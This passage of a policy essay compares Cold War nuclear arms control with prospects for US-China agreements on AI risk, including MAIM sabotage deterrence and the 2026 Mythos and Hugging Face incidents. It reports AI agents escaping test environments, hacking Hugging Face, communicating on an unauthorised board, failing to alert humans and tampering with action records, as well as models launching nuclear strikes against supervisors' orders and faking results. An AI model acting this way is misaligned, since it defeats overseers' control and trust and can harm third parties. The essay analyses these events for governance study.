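Laird and Packard regretted this as soon as Congress looked more generous. In 1971 the United States asked for four sites to the Soviets' one, then for two to one, before settling for equality. The Defense Department and its allies did preserve the right to research new kinds of defence, and they secured a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Rogers and Smith saw the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard saw it as a way to hold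 the Soviets back until America was ready to build.

Nixon presented the agreements to Congress in Schelling's language, as a way to reduce the causes of fear on both sides, although he was privately sceptical of stability through mutual vulnerability. The Interim Agreement gave some grounds for scepticism, because it capped missiles but did not limit how many warheads each could carry. The Nixon administration counted on having about 3,200 MIRV warheads when it expired in 1977. The number of warheads grew while the number of targets stayed fixed, which by Schelling's reasoning made a first strike more tempting, as he later recognised.

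Cameron finds that the superpowers' clearest common fears were about other countries getting nuclear weapons. Both were afraid of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought Moscow might treat German nuclear weapons as a reason for war. Both also feared that the spread of the bomb to other countries could draw them into regional wars and weaken their influence. These worries helped to produce the partial test ban of 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. But because the danger came from third countries, neither superpower had to give up much to the other to reduce it.

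### Two ideas of stability

In the 1980s the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted stability, but they meant different things by it. The United States estimated in 1980 that the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and 20 percent on submarines. The American shares were 24 percent on land and 50 percent at sea. Missiles in silos are easy to find, unlike submarines. A treaty that singled out land-based missiles as destabilising would therefore cut mainly Soviet forces.

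President Ronald Reagan's administration asked for such a treaty in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which opened in 1982. Its argument was respectable, since a missile with ten warheads in a fixed silo is both a good weapon for a first strike and a good target for one. But in *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron shows that the administration played down the ability of new American submarine missiles and cruise missiles to destroy Soviet silos too. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan in private, "We want to affect their force structure."

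Reagan also wanted a missile defence in space, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov objected in 1983 that it would leave the other side unable to retaliate. Kosygin had rejected this argument against missile defences when McNamara made it at Glassboro in 1967. The two governments had since roughly swapped positions, and each government's position suited its own weapons.

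Both sides also feared a first strike, and each blamed the other's missiles. The former Pentagon official Paul Nitze had warned in 1976 of a "one-sided instability" in Moscow's favour. In fact, by 1979 only about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American attack, though American analysts thought as many as 650 might.

START I, which the two governments signed in July 1991, settled the main disputes as follows:

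| Issue | Washington in 1985 | Moscow in 1985 | Treaty in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits, tied to missile cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Cut more than other weapons | No special cuts | Cut by half |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban above 600 km range | Allowed, with lenient counting |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban above 600 km range | High limit outside the treaty, unchecked |
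| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed |

Moscow got what it wanted only on mobile missiles. The treaty formally allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules favoured bombers, where the United States was stronger. An internal Soviet analysis projected that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

Mikhail Gorbachev knew the bargain was uneven, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He accepted it partly because he needed to spend less on arms and, by 1991, wanted Western aid. He also thought that small advantages did not matter as long as each side could devastate the other. He may have believed in mutual vulnerability more sincerely than any other leader in this history, and he made the largest concessions. A leader who cares more about the common danger than about the balance of forces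 can get an agreement, but probably on the rival's terms.

Cameron concludes that the idea of stability had no significant independent effect on the outcome. That may go slightly too far, because experts in the Soviet foreign ministry agreed with the Americans that heavy missiles in silos were dangerous, and they supported concessions that would move warheads onto safer launchers. Still, Cameron's account makes it hard to treat the treaty as the product of a shared theory of stability, since the Soviet economy was failing and Washington could wait.

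### War by accident

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a war that began by mistake, and they could work together to prevent one without settling whose weapons were to blame. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which carried written messages by teleprinter. The agreement did not limit any weapons.

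The accident measures agreement of September 1971 went further. Each government promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It would tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to one of its weapons exploding and create a risk of war. It would also warn the other if its early-warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It would announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

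These promises needed no inspectors, because a government whose missile had gone astray had a strong reason to say so: silence might bring a retaliatory attack. In 1969 testimony that Adler quotes, Schelling said that accidental war was mainly a problem of "information and decision rather than sheer mechanical accident". The hotline and the 1971 agreement supplied information, but they did not require either side to explain why it had so many missiles or to build fewer.

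Loss of control over AI is like an accidental launch in that no government orders it and both countries may suffer. Much of the 1971 agreement could be adapted to it. Each government could promise to keep its country's systems under control and to warn the other if one escaped. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had entered a Chinese government network instead, a prompt explanation from Washington could have mattered a great deal.

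But a warning would do less to reduce the underlying danger with AI than with nuclear weapons. A stray missile threatens both countries mainly because the victim may retaliate, so a timely explanation can prevent most of the harm. An AI system that has escaped is still loose after the governments have explained what happened. The government may also hear about the escape late, because a private company runs the system and the system may be hiding what it does.

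Prevention could also require a bigger sacrifice with AI than with nuclear weapons. Better locks on a warhead don't stop it from working when a president orders its use. Keeping an AI system under control may mean delaying it for months, which a government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to do. And while everyone in 1963 accepted that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, officials still disagree about whether a serious loss of control over AI is possible. A hotline for reporting one is therefore easier to agree on than a limit that would prevent it.

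### Agreements between states that want different things

Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States deceives itself about what its rivals want. In his view, Washington equates stability with preserving the existing international order, which Russia and China want to replace. He says Americans made the same mistake about the Soviet Union. They took the ABM Treaty as proof that both sides accepted mutual vulnerability, and expected it to discourage the Soviets from building large offensive forces. But the greatest build-up of Soviet missiles designed to destroy American ones came after the treaty. He favours talking to Moscow and Beijing but not negotiating with them.

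Trachtenberg is right that the rivals often wanted different things. The history of START supports him, although Washington gained more than Moscow. But his conclusion depends on a stronger premise, that states with opposed aims cannot make an agreement worth having. The ABM Treaty is good evidence against that premise. The Soviet government and two quarrelling factions in Washington supported the treaty for different reasons, and it lasted for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Moscow violated it by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which it admitted in 1989 was illegal, but neither side built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty was in force.

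The Soviet build-up is weaker evidence than it looks, because SALT I let both sides add warheads to their missiles, and the United States started doing so four years before the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg's better example is the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, is a counterexample. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia halted data exchanges in 2023, but both countries said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Those statements were harder to check without inspections, but neither government found it worthwhile to renounce the limits openly.

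### The end of New START

New START, which had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February 2026. That left both arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than fifty years. The Los Angeles Times reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but that Donald Trump did not commit to doing so.

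The governments disagreed about which countries' weapons a treaty should cover. American officials said a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China was expanding its arsenal, which experts expect to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Russia answered that a treaty should also include Britain and France. According to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), China refuses to join negotiations while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

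The Cold War agreements assumed a contest between two large arsenals. Washington now worries about two rivals, and a balance that reassures it about Russia does not reassure it about China. This does not mean that anyone has stopped fearing nuclear war. The war in Ukraine also did a lot of damage to arms control. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, he said he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Moscow's defeat. That quarrel might have kept the inspectors from coming back even if the two governments had kept the same view of nuclear danger.

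Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor to the treaty. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was still complaining that the negotiations should have begun "yesterday". Washington and Moscow had found it easier to agree on communication, and on the day the treaty expired they agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021.

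## Whether AI dangers can give rivals a common fear

Henry Kissinger, who helped to negotiate the 1972 agreements as Nixon's national security adviser, came to think that the United States and China could reach similar agreements on AI. He and the political scientist Graham Allison argued for this in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). In their account, the superpowers developed a common fear of nuclear war only slowly.

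In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international authority should own all nuclear weapons. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The two countries agreed to limit their arsenals only after each could destroy the other no matter which struck first. American intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if an American first strike succeeded.

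This history gives some hope for AI arms control because it suggests that governments can learn to fear the same thing, though a horrifying demonstration may not be enough to make them do so.

### What made nuclear fear easy to share

By the late 1960s, the effects of nuclear war were visible and measurable, both sides were about equally exposed, the cause of the danger was known, and winning would have gained either side little. The dangers of AI have these properties only in part.

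Hiroshima left no doubt that the danger of nuclear weapons was real, and Washington and Moscow each knew that the other had seen the same pictures. But it also made the weapon more attractive, and Moscow responded with a crash programme to build one. AI has so far produced computer break-ins and alarming test results, but no disaster on that scale. Officials who worry about human extinction have to extrapolate from small incidents, which sceptical officials can refuse to do.

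Soviet and American physicists could also calculate the damage from a nuclear weapon. They would get much the same blast radius, which made it hard to dismiss the rival's figures as propaganda. They could estimate how bad a war would be, but nobody could measure how likely one was. With AI, both the likelihood and the severity of a disaster are uncertain. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers are trying to reverse-engineer AI systems into parts that people can understand, but that these methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

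A government that is as exposed to a danger as its rival cannot assume the rival would suffer more. By the late 1960s, neither superpower could protect its cities from nuclear attack. Exposure to AI dangers is less even, because a country with the best models can use them to fix weaknesses in its own software before anyone else finds them.

A government that knows what causes a danger knows what it has to bargain about. A nuclear explosion has an obvious physical cause, and a missile's path usually shows who launched it, although Kosygin and McNamara still disagreed at Glassboro about which weapons caused the danger. But when AI agents break into a computer network, the victim may not know whether anyone ordered them to.

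The most important difference is probably what the winner gets. Once both nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, no gain from a war could justify the destruction, and neither government had a motive to play down the danger. AI offers the winner a great deal. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which at least make superpowers cautious, with AI, which people expect to improve medicine and cut carbon emissions. Nuclear physics has peaceful uses too, but a treaty can limit warheads without restricting power stations. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI systems often do exactly the same thing.

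### Which dangers threaten both countries

The comparison comes out differently for each kind of AI danger.

| Danger | Would it hurt both countries? | Could both governments recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, if it is severe; a small accident may hurt only one | Easily afterwards, but not beforehand |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes, if criminals are responsible; mainly the victim, if a state is | They could see the damage, but perhaps not the culprit |
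| Biological misuse by non-state groups | Yes, if the disease spreads | Yes, though AI's part in it may be hard to prove |
| Unintended military escalation | Yes | Yes, because both already understand nuclear war |
| Dominance by the rival | No | Each recognises it only as something the other might do |

A terrorist with a home-made pathogen comes closest to a danger both governments could fear in the same way. An epidemic would spread across borders, neither government would gain from it, and neither would have to blame the other. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups is a bigger threat from advanced AI than war between great powers. Esposito (2026), in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, also sees a shared American and Chinese interest in keeping dangerous models away from non-state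 actors, but doubts it will lead to verifiable treaties. Kissinger and Allison find a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow told each other how they kept their weapons away from terrorists, because each could become the target of a bomb stolen from the other.

Even if China and the United States were equally afraid of terrorists, they could disagree about the remedy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model without the company's safeguards. The best models with published weights are Chinese, and according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, Chinese policy is unlikely to retreat far from openness unless something sudden happens. China would therefore lose more than the United States from a ban on publishing dangerous models.

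Military escalation is easy to recognise as a danger because it could end in nuclear war, which both governments already fear. Some evidence suggests that AI could make it more likely. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in nuclear crises. When Claude played against itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, it used them on the sixth turn, but the game continued until the fortieth. In both games the players had a record of carrying out their threats, which should have kept the peace according to classical deterrence theory. The results suggest that credible threats cannot be relied on to prevent escalation, though the two games went too differently to establish that such threats cause it. Fujimoto and Benz also describe tests of twelve models in which some launched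 nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

Generals in either country can repeat such experiments on their own models, so they do not have to take a rival's word for the results. Most other evidence about AI lacks this advantage. The results still may not persuade an officer who thinks that slow decisions would lose the war anyway.

A severe loss of control would probably hurt both the United States and China, since the harm from an AI system that people could not shut down could spread across borders. Recognising the danger in time would be difficult, because much of the best evidence is inside American companies, and Beijing has reasons to suspect warnings from them or from Washington. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

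Whether rival governments share a fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks depends largely on who is attacking. Both governments want to stop criminals from emptying banks or shutting down hospitals. But each also has hackers of its own, and probably wants better AI tools than the other side has. Both can therefore fear what criminals would do with a model while wanting to use the same model themselves.

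### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think fear of a rival's dominance can keep the peace, though such fear looks like the least promising basis for restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

If one state were about to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals would have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. The state might use the system to develop weapons they could not counter, or it might lose control of the system and endanger them along with everyone else. The rivals could start by covertly sabotaging its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. A state that expects this response has much less reason to try for a monopoly.

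MAIM would rely on the United States and China both having vulnerable data centres, so they would not need to agree on the threat. Beijing could think runaway AI is a fantasy and still want to stop an American monopoly, while Washington could worry about both runaway AI and a rival's monopoly.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that those data centres are vulnerable because they are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They want governments to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, keep talking about where the red lines are, and add inspections later. Their clearest red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

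Most of the criticism concerns whether the threat would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise three main objections to the proposal, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack, and that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block the attack meant to stop it.

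Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The threshold model supports this objection. In the model, a leading state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent expects to gain about 82 from racing in secret while its rival holds back, on a scale where winning is worth 100. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project and returning both states to where they started, cheating is still worth about 8, so the state still cheats. Sabotage deters this state only if, when it succeeds, it also inflicts a further loss of more than about 9. If sabotage succeeds only half the time, that loss has to be more than 82, which probably means something close to war.

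Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even when it fails to stop the project. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and everyone else would see its refusal to negotiate as a warning about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the threat as a way to slow a rival and expose its intentions, which is a weaker effect than deterrence.

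Deterrence by sabotage also depends on knowing what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways this could go wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and recommend an attack. Or they might count chips carefully but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model it had built for far less than its American competitors spent.

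Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about that, but a doctrine of attacking early makes a mistaken report more likely to start a war. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual vulnerability allowed an unsure government to wait, whereas a government that waits under MAIM may lose its only chance to attack. This arrangement is unstable in the sense Schelling used when writing about missiles.

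Another objection is that China may not fear American superintelligence as much as MAIM requires. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises that MAIM needs, starting with Beijing's expectation that American superintelligence would end Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power. If Beijing expects to stay only a few months behind, it has no reason to risk a war. MAIM therefore does need the two governments to agree on how much power superintelligence would bring. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts see this as clearly as American ones, but Mazarr reads the evidence as showing that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition with no moment of sudden defeat.

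China's behaviour in 2026 gives a little support to Mazarr. When Chinese officials became alarmed about an American model that summer, they drew up possible responses to American sanctions, such as putting American AI companies on a restricted list, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They were not preparing any immediate action against the companies. The support is limited because covert sabotage would be hard to see from outside and nobody thought the model was superintelligent.

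Some who see merit in this kind of deterrence doubt that it would last. *Against racing to AGI* notes that better hardware and algorithms would make dangerous projects harder to find and stop, although the delay might give researchers more time to work on safety. While deterrence lasted, there would always be a risk that someone in the chain of command had not received the latest orders.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves harder to hurt by dispersing data centres and improving cybersecurity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. These proposals are closer to Cold War practice, in which each side protected its means of retaliation. But a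 data centre that can survive sabotage can also keep training a dangerous system, so resilience addresses the fear of attack better than the fear of losing control of AI.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software and escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, the company set up Project Glasswing to let organisations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use the model to find weaknesses in their own software. None of the eleven partners that ChinaTalk lists is Chinese, but few of the Chinese commentators it surveyed doubted Anthropic's claims.

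In May the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led officials to discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. This was a considerable change for the Trump administration. Sullivan said it had shown little interest when he recommended the talks during the transition.

But they were alarmed about different things. The Business Times reports that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible weapon against China and asked why Anthropic was denying them access for ordinary purposes. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in his September warning about cyberattacks, but he did not accuse anyone of having used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). President Trump said in July that he was considering more controls on AI but did not want the United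 States to come in "second to China". A White House spokesperson said the administration was trying to widen its lead.

Like the bombing of Hiroshima, Mythos made a new technology look worth having as well as dangerous. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by it "to the point of despair". In the threshold model, a demonstration like this can raise a government's estimates of both the risk and the prize, so it may not make restraint more attractive.

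The break-in at Hugging Face that July was a better candidate for a common fear, because nobody had ordered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The tests required the models to exploit real software flaws. When some tasks proved impossible, the models looked for ways out of their test environments instead.

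An investigation by the AI research organisation METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People at first thought one or two agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. ChinaTalk adds that none of the agents alerted a human, and that at least a fifth were interested in tampering with the records of their actions.

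OpenAI and METR, which worked with Redwood Research, both published Chinese translations of their reports. A newspaper of China's science ministry drew on them for a sober account, in which it stressed that no human had told the agents to attack and asked how anyone could detect such behaviour in time. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence. He wrote, much as an American safety researcher might have, that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in.

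Other Chinese coverage treated the incident as an American failure. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after leading American models refused to process the details. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, quoted experts who concluded from the incident that countries should cooperate and stop blocking each other's technology. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing expects such threats to reach China eventually but does not yet feel much urgency.

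After the Hugging Face incident, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA. Australia is an American ally, but a rival that made the same discovery would have had more reason to suspect espionage.

After a summit in late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent getting into computers without permission would be a likely reason to use it. The summer's events had made that easy to imagine, but how much they contributed to the agreement is unclear.

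Better investigations could make future incidents more persuasive to rivals. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Such access would help a rival government distinguish an accident from a cover story. But METR is an American organisation, so Beijing may want Chinese experts to see the evidence too.

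### Scientists who already share the fear

Kissinger and Allison proposed that American and Chinese scientists advise their leaders together, outside formal negotiations. A similar effort was already under way. The Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023.

At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement proposing red lines for AI. Under the proposal, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should gain undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about these abilities. In Venice that September, the group called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

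These scientists agreed on a list of dangers that included loss of control, and largely on what to do about them. Their governments did not quickly reach the same agreement. Two months after the Beijing statement, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls.

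A delay of this kind fits Adler's account of the ABM Treaty, which he traces to ideas that experts had been discussing for years. AI experts have less time, and McNamara points out that they are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. An official who hears a warning from someone with shares in an AI company may reasonably wonder whether the warning is also marketing.

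Official and corporate documents from the United States and China show some agreement about AI risks, but mostly about the less frightening ones. Siddiqui and Richardson (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 such documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in concerns about whether algorithms are transparent and systems reliable. The two governments may share these concerns partly because they can do so without giving up anything they need for a race.

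### Whether the prize defeats the analogy

Kissinger and Allison thought that the two leading AI powers had only a short time to agree on rules. They wanted the American and Chinese leaders to meet in private and tell each other how they judged the danger. They acknowledged that agreement would be hard because private companies lead AI development, the technology is hard to observe, and it develops too fast for negotiations that take decades. They did not expect a pause, because no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor would use to threaten its survival.

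Pessimists think AI dangers can't give rivals a common fear while they believe one side can win the AI race. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. In the pessimists' view, fear of nuclear war gave rivals a reason to cooperate only because neither side could win one.

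In the threshold model, the leading state's willingness to accept mutual restraint depends heavily on the size of the prize. If winning is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the state refuses restraint until it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 41 percent, up from 5.2 percent. But if it also thinks a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold drops back to about 6 percent. A very large prize undermines the nuclear analogy only if leaders can imagine the prize more vividly than the catastrophe. They probably can at the moment, because nobody has seen such a catastrophe and companies promise the prize every day.

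There are also good reasons to doubt that the prize is so large. One argument, published in Lawfare, is that a temporary lead brings little reward, because weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them and AI is easier to copy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance would let one country dominate the other. Fearon thinks that even a country with far better AI could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, since it could never be sure of destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons or stopping those that were left.

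Many Chinese officials already seem to take something like this view. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that these officials see several races, and that using AI in factories and robots matters as much to them as having the most powerful model. Remler suspects this is partly an excuse for being behind. Either way, belief in a single decisive prize appears strongest in Washington, and a deal is hardest to reach when the country that is ahead thinks it has the most to win. Persuading Beijing to take loss of control seriously would not be enough if American leaders still thought stopping meant giving up the prize.

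## What American and Chinese leaders say they fear from AI

On 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI, eleven days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. In a New York Times report that Infobae carried in Spanish, Lily Kuo called it the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

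Chen lists six dangers, and none of them is an AI system acting against the people who run it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* nonetheless summarised him as warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the paper that his assessment matched private thinking in Beijing. If that summary were right, China's top security official would share the fear that most worries American safety researchers.

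### Chen Yixin's six threats

Chen puts political security first. He writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and to set people against each other. He calls this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Kuo the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made, a case in which the AI does exactly what its user wants.

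Chen next turns to cyberattacks. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he treats Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as the start of a new phase, in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. He objects that such models make attacks cheaper and easier for people who already want to attack. This is the closest his list comes to loss of control, since an AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company without orders would do much the same damage, but he does not discuss that case.

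His third danger is espionage. Foreign intelligence agencies can use AI to collect and sort state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chen also blames Chinese users who type sensitive material into foreign AI products. As a recent example, Kuo cites Anthropic's statement a week earlier that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was sending its users' queries to Claude, including surveillance video linked to the Chinese military.

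The fourth is monopoly. In Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen accuses unnamed countries of using their lead in algorithms and computing power to blacklist companies, restrict technology and control industry standards in the name of national security. He plainly means the United States. This fear of dominance complicates any negotiation because the export controls he lists as a danger are Washington's response to its own fear of Chinese dominance.

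The fifth, the strain on social governance, is the only one that could arise without an enemy. Chen's concern here is that AI is developing faster than laws, ethical rules and regulators can follow. He does not mention a loss of control over AI, though it could fit under this heading.

Chen turns last to war, using the American and Israeli war against Iran as his example. He says AI moved from a supporting role to a key one there by combining intelligence, helping with decisions and identifying targets. In his view, whoever gets the most accurate perception, judgement and strikes from algorithms will hold the initiative, and China must not lose that advantage. He does not mention the danger that AI might start a war nobody wanted.

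So at least five of the six threats involve a foreign rival or some other hostile actor, and Chen's remedies follow from that. He wants stronger party leadership, more security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, and Chinese chips and software to replace foreign ones. He also asks for fair international rules, but China could carry out nearly everything else on his list without American agreement. The article opens with praise for the technology, and in a passage translated in Cowhig's *2026* (2026), Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen does not mention the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace, which were in the news that weekend.

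### Where Chinese texts do mention loss of control

Xi had been more direct two months earlier, in his 17 July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. He had used the term in January about future technologies in general.

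It is hard to tell how much he meant by it. Arcesati points out that "controllability" has long been a common word in Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese writing. It derives two meanings from general usage: a thing stops following rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. These meanings would cover an AI agent that escapes from a test and, arguably, a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

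Arcesati sees one hint that Xi has unsafe systems in mind. Xi distinguishes "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, and inherent risks would include flaws in a model's design. But in the same paragraph of the speech where he calls for human control, Xi also asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual description of American export controls.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document published in September 2025, is more specific than either leader's statements. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, issued it with help from universities, research institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Its appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control at the top of its principles. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers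 to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also identifies a detailed passage in the framework warning that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical arms, and that developers should therefore keep such material out of their training data.

This concern predates the incidents of 2026. The first version of the framework, from September 2024, mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and slips out of human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version mostly added practical measures, such as kill switches, testing, and instructions for each stage of a system's life. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence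 Laboratory as saying that its purposes include protecting humanity's long-term survival.

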